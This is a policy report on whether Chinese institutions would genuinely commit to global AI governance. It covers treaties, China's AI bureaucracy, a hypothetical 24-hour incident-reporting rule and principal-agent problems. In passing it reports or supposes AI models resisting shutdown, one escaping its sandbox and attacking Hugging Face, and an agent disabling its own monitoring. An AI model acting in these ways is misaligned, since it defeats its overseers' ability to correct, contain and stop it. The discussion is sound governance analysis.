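# Securing genuine buy-in from Chinese institutions for global AI governance

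## What would genuine buy-in mean, and why does so much depend on China's?

Global AI governance is the effort to manage the risks of artificial intelligence through rules that apply across borders. It includes treaties, technical standards, joint testing, and understandings between governments about what their companies and armed forces may build, though much of this exists only as proposals. The more ambitious proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Several leading developers of these models are in China, so most plans for a binding agreement need China as a party. Genuine buy-in means that a country accepts a commitment in a way that changes what its responsible institutions do, even when that means giving something up.

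### From a signature to a shared aim

An imaginary treaty might require only two things of a developer. The developer must notify an international office before training any model above a set amount of compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that AI models need), and must stop if tests during training show the model resisting shutdown.

When China's foreign minister signs a treaty, the government publicly assents to it, but the signature alone changes nothing in any data centre. If the treaty still needs ratification, the signature does not yet bind China to its rules. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

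Ratification makes the rule binding in international law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Even after ratification, an engineer in Hangzhou may not have received any instruction to follow the rule.

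Compliance means doing what the agreement requires, for whatever reason. Suppose that for three years every Chinese developer files its notices and no tested model resists shutdown. The developers may be obeying the rule, or they may lack the chips to train anything large enough to cause trouble, in which case the rule has required only some paperwork from them.

Suppose a Chinese developer has the chips to train a new model, and an American rival has just released a better one. Halfway through the training run, a test shows the new model evading a shutdown command, and the regulator orders a halt. The developer stops the run, even though it must write off months of work and its home city loses a showpiece. Outsiders would learn far more from compliance at such a loss than from three years of forms filed on time.

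Sharing the aim goes further still, because officials and engineers who share it would want the shutdown test even if the treaty lapsed. They would see a model that nobody can switch off as a danger to themselves. A government can share the aim or sign a treaty without doing the other.

The study of arms control distinguishes adaptation from learning. Adaptation is a change of behaviour for tactical reasons, as when the regulator enforces the shutdown rule because a breach would bring sanctions. Learning is a change in what an institution believes or wants. Outsiders can hardly tell the two apart while the incentives stay the same. If the threat of sanctions fades, a regulator that has only adapted will neglect the tests, while one that has learned will keep running them. Adaptation is still useful because it can turn into learning, as ministries hire specialists who come to believe in the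 work and whose careers depend on it. Until then, someone has to keep the incentives in place.

### A working definition

Outsiders cannot see what a government believes, so a usable definition has to lean on things they can at least partly observe. Four conditions, taken together, would amount to genuine buy-in:

1. The top leadership accepts the aim. In the example, China's leaders accept that developers must abandon some training runs, and they tell their own officials so as well as foreign audiences.
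2. A body with real authority becomes responsible. Some identifiable organ can stop a run over the objections of a ministry, a province or a favoured company.
3. The people who build and use AI behave differently. Laboratories run the tests and act on the results, data-centre operators report large runs, and other users, the armed forces among them, keep to whatever the agreement requires of them.
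4. The change lasts when it hurts, for instance when a rival pulls ahead or when China no longer needs anything from the other parties.

None of these conditions is enough alone. If top leaders accept a commitment but no body is responsible for carrying it out, the result is only speeches. A responsible body without their backing will lose its first serious dispute, and even a sincere order from Beijing can fail if local officials have other priorities. Changed behaviour may reflect a shortage of chips rather than the commitment. The hardest condition to test in advance is endurance when a commitment requires sacrifice, because one that never has gives no evidence of whether it would last.

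The definition does not require learning. A government that dislikes an agreement but keeps it for twenty years, including several times when doing so requires sacrifice, has bought in for every practical purpose. The definition applies just as well to the United States as to China.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

For one side to accept another's aim, both must mean the same thing by it. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes this harder because it covers both "safety" and "security," and a Chinese official can use it without choosing between them. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide by Bit Wise for readers outside China, defines AI safety as systems behaving as intended and causing no unintended harm, and AI security as protecting systems from outside threats or misuse.

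The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, uses the word "security" in its own English title. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly preferred "safety" in its translation, reasoning that the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with sabotage.

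The standard's content is a bigger difficulty than its translation. Its appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which covers violations of "socialist core values". That group starts with incitement to subvert state power and also includes harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 risks is about a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon.

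The testing rules have the same tilt. A provider needs at least 50 test questions for each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 for each of the others. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords, with at least 200 for each political risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination, and no minimum for anything else. Bit Wise concluded that political censorship was the main concern of the 2024 draft. An earlier technical document had told developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but the national standard dropped that passage. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a companion draft on training data, includes a translator's summary in which "safety and security" covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation,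 and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

Analysts disagree about how much follows from this. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw it as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, replied that ten of those companies had also contributed to the content standards, and that the pledge should probably be read the same way as the standards. Its researcher asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock replies about official support for ethnic cultures and named no programme.

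The test is good evidence that the censorship works but weak evidence about the pledge, since a company can filter answers about Xinjiang and also want its models to obey a shutdown command. The standard also applies to services for the public, where content is likely to be the main concern. Other Chinese documents discuss loss of control, including a governance framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also administers the content standard.

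The American vocabulary has changed as well. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that is sharply critical of Beijing, describes how the Biden administration tied AI safety to testing, transparency and civil rights. The second Trump administration revoked that framework, called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two governments could therefore endorse "AI safety" in the same communiqué when one means regime stability, the other means political neutrality and competitive advantage, and neither has in mind a model that resists shutdown. A treaty that names the behaviour it forbids leaves much less room for such different readings.

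### Where the claim about China comes from

The idea that Chinese buy-in is the central problem, in the form examined here, comes from the post "Local Detours on a Narrow Path". The post was written for a policy sprint organised by Apart Research, an AI safety research group, where the task was to red-team a treaty proposal, or look for ways it would fail.

The proposal was *A Narrow Path*, by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI. They regard superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, as an extinction threat and set out a plan in three phases. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape their environment, and they would require licences for models above a certain size. Politically independent national regulators would enforce these rules,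 with powers ranging from halting a training run to dissolving a company. The second phase would add international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing the arrangement, and the third would turn to developing transformative AI safely.

The post argues that these regulators could not exist in China as described. Chinese regulators answer to the Party, local governments protect the companies that bring them growth, labs can split up training runs to stay under a compute limit, and the national government may lose interest in the treaty once it can make its own advanced chips. Since no AI treaty exists to study, the post draws on other industries and invented scenarios, so it can list plausible failures but not show how likely they are. Its conclusion is also weaker than the claim people take from it. One version says buy-in from Chinese institutions "might be the central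 high-level challenge" for global AI governance, while another calls it only "a high-level challenge".

### The argument for centrality

The post asserts China's importance more than it argues for it, but the argument is not hard to reconstruct.

Few countries can build frontier AI, and the leading developers are overwhelmingly American and Chinese, although companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also train large models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes limits on the scale of AI training and on dangerous research, therefore centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. An agreement between two governments could cover most of the frontier, whereas a climate agreement needs dozens of large emitters. But with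 so few parties, the whole agreement can fail if one defects (breaks or leaves it, openly or in secret, because it benefits from doing so).

Restraint by either the United States or China is fragile if the other does not join it. If American laboratories stopped at some dangerous threshold and Chinese laboratories carried on, the world would gain roughly the time it takes the Chinese laboratories to catch up. The Americans would know this and would be under pressure to resume before then. Nuclear history gives a mixed precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held for most states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and then tested a bomb. The world has survived these exceptions, but people who expect superintelligence to escape control think that even one country building it would be disastrous.

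The agreement's designers have tried to plan for states that don't join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out sanctions and asset restrictions against states that pursue superintelligence, and recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against their facilities if other methods fail. These threats might deter a small country, but carrying them out against China would mean attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed state, so in practice China has to join the agreement.

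The remaining part of the argument concerns promises on paper, which may be worse than none. The reason is that a country may relax in response. Let *G* be what it gains by lowering its guard when the other side keeps its word, *L* what it loses by lowering its guard when the other side cheats, and *p* the probability that the promise holds. Relying on the promise pays only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or in other words *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

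If a broken promise would do nine times as much harm as a kept one would do good, trusting it makes sense only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be kept. Anyone who thinks that losing the AI race, or losing control of the winner's AI, would be a catastrophe will demand even greater reliability. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme in violation of it, as Boris Yeltsin admitted two decades later.

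Inspection reduces how much buy-in a treaty needs, because a country that catches cheating early loses less. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify every party's compliance. MIRI's leaders wrote the book, so the draft is not independent support for MIRI's view. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that no credible mechanisms currently exist to check claims about model capabilities, training runs or safety measures.

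This part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because a hollow signature does harm only if other governments rely on it, and they can sign without relaxing their own precautions. Countries also sometimes strengthen weak agreements later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A hollow Chinese signature would do the most harm where another country had stopped doing something in return for it.

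### The American objection

All of this assumes that the other side is ready to sign, which "Local Detours" doubts. It warns that talk of Chinese bad faith could become self-fulfilling, and concedes that the United States and the leading AI laboratories "may currently be a more significant roadblock" than China. Events in the autumn of 2026 gave that concession considerable support.

On 14 September, after industry leaders called for a slowdown, Donald Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, but said it would monitor the technology through the Department of Justice. Xinhua, China's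 state news agency, covered the speech in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 24 September, while Xi Jinping was visiting the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep it "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Leaders of American AI companies disagree about the dangers of AI. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on leading firms to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk wanted safety measures to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the dangers. At the White House on 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews,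 and praised their "self-policing". Voluntary reviews may do some good in the United States, but they give Beijing no commitment that it could hold Washington to.

On 19 November Trump addressed the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and news agencies report one word of his speech differently. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), which uses quotations from Agence France-Presse, has "any form of globalist regulation". *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also has "globalist", which fits the UN speech. "Robust" regulation would include strict American law as well as a treaty, while "globalist" refers to rules from abroad.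 Under either wording, he opposed a binding international agreement. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" in need of very careful management, so he accepted that there was a risk but objected to the remedy. Days earlier, his own government had moved to tighten Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad.

A new president might change the policy, but Chinese negotiators would still have to consider the American record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. In 2018 it abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. It quit the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Several of these exits were lawful uses of a withdrawal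 clause, and Washington had accused Russia of violating the intermediate-range missile treaty before leaving it. But a government deciding whether to halt its best laboratory will care less about legality than about whether the bargain is likely to outlast an American election. The United States, like other countries, has trouble meeting the condition that a change in behaviour should last even when it hurts.

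American laboratories lead, so they are likely to reach a dangerous threshold first. A Chinese pause without an American one would hardly delay that, so American restraint matters more for timing.

### What is left of "central"

China's buy-in is central in the sense that no agreement on frontier AI can work without China, but the same argument applies equally to the United States. The record of late 2026 does not support calling China the biggest obstacle, because the US government was openly refusing international rules while the Chinese government was asking for them.

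The Chinese case does differ in two ways. First, outsiders have fewer ways of finding out whether China is keeping a promise. Lawsuits, leaks to the press and hostile congressional committees regularly expose what American companies and agencies would prefer to hide, and China has far less of any of these. Second, Beijing's position has not really been tested. Xi risks little by calling for human control while the American president rules out the rules that would enforce it, and a government that expects the other side to refuse can easily sound generous. Outsiders can only judge how much of the Chinese offer is genuine by what Chinese institutions do when keeping a commitment means giving something up.

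## Which Chinese institutions would have to act, and would an order from Beijing reach them?

Diplomats would negotiate an AI agreement with China, but they control no data centres, laboratories or regulators. Many other bodies do, and an agreement would need something different from each. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing from mid-2026 on the planned AI safety talks between the two governments, describes most of them, down to the officials in charge. Power divides roughly like this:

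| Body | What it controls | What its consent would deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee and the Party commissions beneath it | Final decisions, and the direction of ministries on security, cyberspace and science | The power to settle disputes among all the others |
| State Council, through the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic plans, investment, data-centre infrastructure | Leverage over where large computing sites go and who pays for them |
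| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Talks with other governments | A text and a contact point, but no obedience from other ministries |
| Ministry of Commerce | China's own export controls and other trade tools | Trade concessions tied to an agreement |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data security, algorithms, registration of generative AI services | The power to keep a model off the public market |
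| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, technical standards, computing hardware | Rules for hardware, and the testing institutes under the ministry |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Safety conditions on publicly funded research |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards | The definitions and thresholds that make a rule usable |
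| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state-security risks | In practice, permission to share sensitive findings with foreigners |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security in companies | Police powers against a company that hides something |
| Local governments | Office space, some computing resources, access to city and provincial leaders | Day-to-day enforcement |
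| State-backed laboratories | Expertise in building and testing models | Tests that foreign specialists would take seriously |
| Private companies | The models, the logs and the engineers | The first warning of an incident |

The armed forces have their own channel for finding and adopting commercial AI, so an order to the civilian bodies would not reach them.

Below Xi Jinping, no single leader is in charge of AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds posts in the Party's national security commission and in its cyberspace commission, which sits above the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science, while two other vice premiers handle trade and industry. Asia Society interprets this division as deliberate, with Xi balancing senior leaders' portfolios since the 2022 Party congress instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. A rule that affects security,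 industry and trade would therefore probably need Xi's personal backing, and might need it again whenever these leaders disagreed.

Asia Society calls the main weakness an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that no single body has both the expertise to test a frontier model and power over its developer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also trains large models that compete with those it would have to judge.

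The CAC has authority over AI companies, which need its clearance to offer generative AI to the public, but its purpose is different. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" there means security and control of information.

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). China probably does not have such a system yet, since Chen was still calling for one. The United States has much the same gap, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

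### CnAISDA, a safety institute in the form of a network

Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that work to reduce AI risks. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its members are eight institutions that already existed: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

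CnAISDA began in February 2025, although MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the network's website and members on 6 February. Five days later, CnAISDA hosted an event at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which the Institute for AI International Governance, a co-organiser, reported the next day in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

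CnAISDA's leading figures are influential in China. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her in mid-2025.

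The network has ties to the government, but their exact nature is unclear. Fu has written that the network has government support, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an NDRC official publicly confirmed this. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the fullest study of the network, could not establish which ministry backed it but thought it might be the NDRC. The Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reports that the director of an NDRC centre spoke at CnAISDA's plenary session in July 2025, which is consistent with NDRC backing but does not prove it.

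At its start, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Setting it up as a network also meant that the central government did not have to choose between rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been bidding to become the national institute.

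CnAISDA has since become more active. Its members released an expanded set of safety pledges for companies at the July 2025 plenary. A year later it brought together more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants at a closed-door meeting in Shanghai, where Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). The institute still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network", and Asia Society says it tests no models itself.

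The more important growth has happened among CnAISDA's members and at TC260. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. In March TC260 created a working group for AI safety. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. One vice-chair comes from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The group comes closer than CnAISDA to bringing together people who can test models and people who can enforce rules, though it writes standards and cannot enforce them.

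### A 24-hour rule on its way down

Suppose that the American and Chinese leaders agree on a modest rule requiring any developer that has a serious loss-of-control incident to report it to its own government within 24 hours, and that government to inform the other. One such incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

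The Foreign Ministry would bring the agreed text back to Beijing, but it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or MIIT. A Party commission would have to put one agency in charge, and several could claim the job. Early in 2026, many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. CNCERT followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide, and an industry alliance began security tests of cloud providers. This overlap did little harm for a public warning, but a company with 24 hours to report an accident needs to know which office to call.

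It also needs to know what counts as a loss of control. TC260 would have to decide, for example, whether the term covers an agent that copies its files to another server because someone wrote a careless instruction, or whether that is just a bug. Its published priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, but not incident reporting. It could borrow from cybersecurity, where Chinese rules already give network operators only hours to report a serious incident. But a developer that has lost control of its own model may be more reluctant to report it than a hacked company, which can present itself as the victim of an outsider.

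The CAC could make incident reporting a condition of registration. That would let it enforce the rule for chatbots and other public services, but China's rules on generative AI do not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. A dangerous incident might well occur during training or internal testing, months before the company applies for registration.

The city government comes next, and it may have reasons to delay a report. Graylin found that Chinese regional leaders answer for jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A report that the local AI champion has lost control of a model would count against them on most of these. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in start-ups, so a city may part-own the company it is supposed to watch. Without forbidding a report, officials can ask the company to recheck its findings until the day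 allowed for reporting has passed.

Within the company, the first person to apply the rule may be an engineer who finds that an agent has switched off its own monitoring. The engineer may think a colleague changed a setting. A manager may want to wait until after a product launch, and the legal department may argue that the incident was not "serious". Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which developers already regard as a burden. People with that attitude will file a report when the rule plainly requires one, but they are unlikely to look for reasons to file.

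Even an honest report can be delayed on its way back up. If the city, the province and the ministry each take eight hours to check it, a full day passes before anyone tells the foreign government. The security services may also object, because a description of how a model escaped could reveal what it can do or how to attack it.

### What the air-pollution monitors revealed

This is a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the central government, gives a task to an agent, here a city or a company, that wants something else and knows more about what is happening on the ground. Let *C* be what a report costs the agent, *P* the penalty for hiding an incident, and *q* the chance that the principal finds out. A purely self-interested agent reports only if

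*q* × *P* > *C*.

If reporting an incident would delay a product and cost the company 100 million yuan, and Beijing discovers one concealed incident in ten, the penalty for concealment has to exceed a billion yuan to deter it. Beijing can raise the penalty by decree, but it needs inspectors or instruments to raise the chance of discovery.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined China's automation of air monitoring, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the readings. The paper compared the pollution reported just before and just after the change at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. The air does not suddenly get dirtier when monitoring is automated, so a jump in the reported figure shows how much officials had been hiding. Because cities switched on different dates, one spell of bad weather cannot explain the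 pattern.

Reported PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed up. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the study. Reported pollution rose in more than 70 percent of the cities, but the rise was statistically significant in only 33. Underreporting was therefore widespread, but the figure for any one city is often uncertain. In their earlier working paper, Greenstone and colleagues (2020) found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities, where accurate figures would presumably have done the most damage. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests that the false figures had misled the public as well as Beijing.

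Beijing also sent inspectors to make local governments comply. Under the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. "Local Detours", the source of the claim that Chinese buy-in is central, says this changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local authorities. The teams started in Hebei and had covered every province by the end of 2017. They took complaints directly from residents, and their findings could end an official's career.

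Neither method was foolproof. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court convicted them in 2017. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on the private firms that operate the stations, describes a subtler weakness. These firms do not run monitors in their home cities, but a city can still buy other services from the firm that runs its monitors. The study found that air pollution dropped clearly around the time such contracts were signed, which suggests that some cities were buying better readings. A reform had no effect on this buying where the relevant official was 58 or older and so had little prospect of promotion.

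AI incidents would be harder to monitor than air pollution. An air monitor takes readings whether or not anyone in the city wants it to, but no comparable instrument can detect that a model in a data centre has disobeyed its operators. Automatic logs could record how much compute a company uses and perhaps what its agents do, but someone would still have to recognise an incident and report it.

China's disease reporting system had that weakness. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national disease-control centre. But in Wuhan at the end of 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept early cases out of the system. A 24-hour reporting rule for AI would resemble this system more than the air monitors.

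### Three domestic failures, and some remedies

The post "Local Detours" describes three ways a treaty could fail inside China even if the national leadership meant to keep it. In the first, regulators lack the independence to enforce it. In the post's scenario, they make small concessions to laboratories and local officials, such as allowing some under-reporting or a rigged test, until a company is close to superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit. The post cites as evidence China's failed attempts to set up independent electricity regulation in the early 2000s and the case of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's record share offering two days before trading was due to begin, after Ma had publicly criticised China's financial regulation.

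The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators follow political orders. It is weaker evidence that they would fail to enforce a treaty, because the order they followed was very costly to a powerful company. If Xi wanted a laboratory to stop a training run, their lack of independence would help. It becomes dangerous when the leadership loses interest or wants the run to continue.

Campaign-style enforcement is an example of that loss of interest. The leadership declares a problem urgent, agencies send in inspectors, and officials punish some conspicuous offenders. A few months later, attention and inspectors move elsewhere. "Local Detours" cites a 2025 review, *The State of AI Safety in China*, which found that the CAC and the science ministry enforce AI rules in this way and called the result "selective and uneven".

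A campaign raises the chance of being caught and the penalty, but only while it lasts. Companies might report every odd log entry in the first spring after a 24-hour rule takes effect, and almost nothing two years later. Campaigns sometimes have lasting results. The OpenClaw warnings led to a draft practice guide, and central environmental inspections became routine.

"Local Detours" proposes asking for competence, transparency and oversight instead of independence. Its model is civil nuclear power, where Chinese regulators work under Party-led ministries and international inspectors visit some sites. This lower target is sensible, but nuclear regulators supervise a limited number of large, fixed plants, while a company can move an AI model to another data centre in an afternoon.

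The second failure is local protection, in which a city sees a laboratory as its champion, helps it soften its safety assessments and gets inspections delayed. The post cites iFlytek, a speech-technology company with strong backing in Anhui province, and the cloud computing centres of Guizhou. These examples show that provinces value AI companies, but not that they have hidden anything. The pollution study is much better evidence that local officials falsify their reports to Beijing when the truth would hurt them.

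To get round them, the post suggests offering equipment, training and common procedures as technical support, which would also let outsiders see more of what local authorities do. This would be more tactful than a treaty clause that openly expressed distrust of local officials. The post also suggests involving the Party more directly, and cites studies that associate Party involvement with more transparent food-safety regulation and less corruption in companies. But the Party may have been more active in places that were already better governed. The post is unsure about giving the Party more power over regulators.

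The post predicts that the third failure will occur inside companies. It describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models on local and grey-market chips, each small enough to escape the licensing rules. The company's review board certifies that the laboratory is complying, the laboratory merges the models into a far more capable system, and the regulators miss it because they rely on the company's paperwork. The main evidence is Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

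One retailer's misconduct is weak evidence about AI laboratories, and American technology companies have evaded rules too. The post argues more convincingly that Chinese companies face weaker liability and less predictable enforcement, and that their internal reviewers rarely have the standing to stop a founder.

The post's most distinctive remedy is the Party committee (*dangwei*). Any Chinese company with three or more Party members is supposed to have a Party organisation, and at large technology companies this can be a full committee whose secretary is a senior manager. The post argues that if these committees took AI safety seriously, they could pass an order from the leadership directly to the laboratory. They could also help bad news get out of the laboratory, since an engineer whose manager refused to file a report could, in principle, go to the committee.

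A private company's Party committee may not bypass the city, because it usually answers to the local Party organisation, whose leaders also want the company to grow. If the committee's secretary is a senior manager, he or she may want to bury a complaint. Few secretaries could judge whether a model had escaped control. Party committees would be more useful for a 24-hour rule if they reported such incidents to a central office, and if the Party punished secretaries for staying silent but never for a false alarm.

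### What central power can do quickly

China could still carry out an agreement at least as quickly as the United States. Air pollution is again the best evidence. According to VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution*, the United States took at least a decade and two significant recessions after the Clean Air Act of 1970 to cut pollution by a percentage comparable to what China achieved in the first five years of its campaign. Satellites recorded similar declines in China, so local officials did not simply invent the improvement. It helped that China began with much dirtier air and could install equipment that others had spent decades developing. But an American president could not have ordered every state to act on the same timetable or dismissed governors who refused.

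AI policy shows some of the same speed. In March 2026 Beijing's annual AI industry conference marked the opening of a data and AI security testing centre (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). In May CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing*, 2026). In June a US executive order set up classified testing of the most capable models, but companies decide whether to submit them. Chinese companies have much less room to refuse when the leadership wants something.

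Central power works best when the leadership can see whether people have obeyed. In 2020 it could see that Ant's shares were not trading, and if it ordered a training run to stop, it could see whether a large data centre had shut down. It is harder to check whether companies are reporting their own accidents, because a company that reports nothing may have had no accidents or may have hidden them. Harsh penalties for accidents give companies more reason to hide them, so Beijing would have to treat a company that reports promptly much better than one it catches later. Local leaders answer for social stability, so officials would need a good deal of persuading that prompt bad news would not be held against them.

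## What has China's government signed and proposed on AI so far?

Since 2023, China's government has signed or proposed several international texts on AI. Most are declarations, which express governments' views but do not bind them. Only a few created anything that continued after the meeting where it was agreed.

### Declarations, plans and a new organisation

China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with more than two dozen other governments, at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. They agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries should deal with them together, a passage MIRI quotes in its collection of encouraging signals from China. The declaration is not a treaty; it required only further talks and set up no office to check on progress. Its most useful result is the International AI Safety Report,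 a recurring scientific review for which China nominated an expert adviser.

China has been more selective since then. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, but China did not sign. In February 2025, China signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained much less about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

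Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for AI to remain under human control and for tests matched to the level of risk. It also opposed exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures", evidently a reference to American export controls, and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. No other country signed it, and it gave no Chinese ministry a task or a deadline. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an essay from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), treats the Initiative as the "normative foundation" for what came later and the Global AI Governance Action Plan as the shift to practical cooperation.

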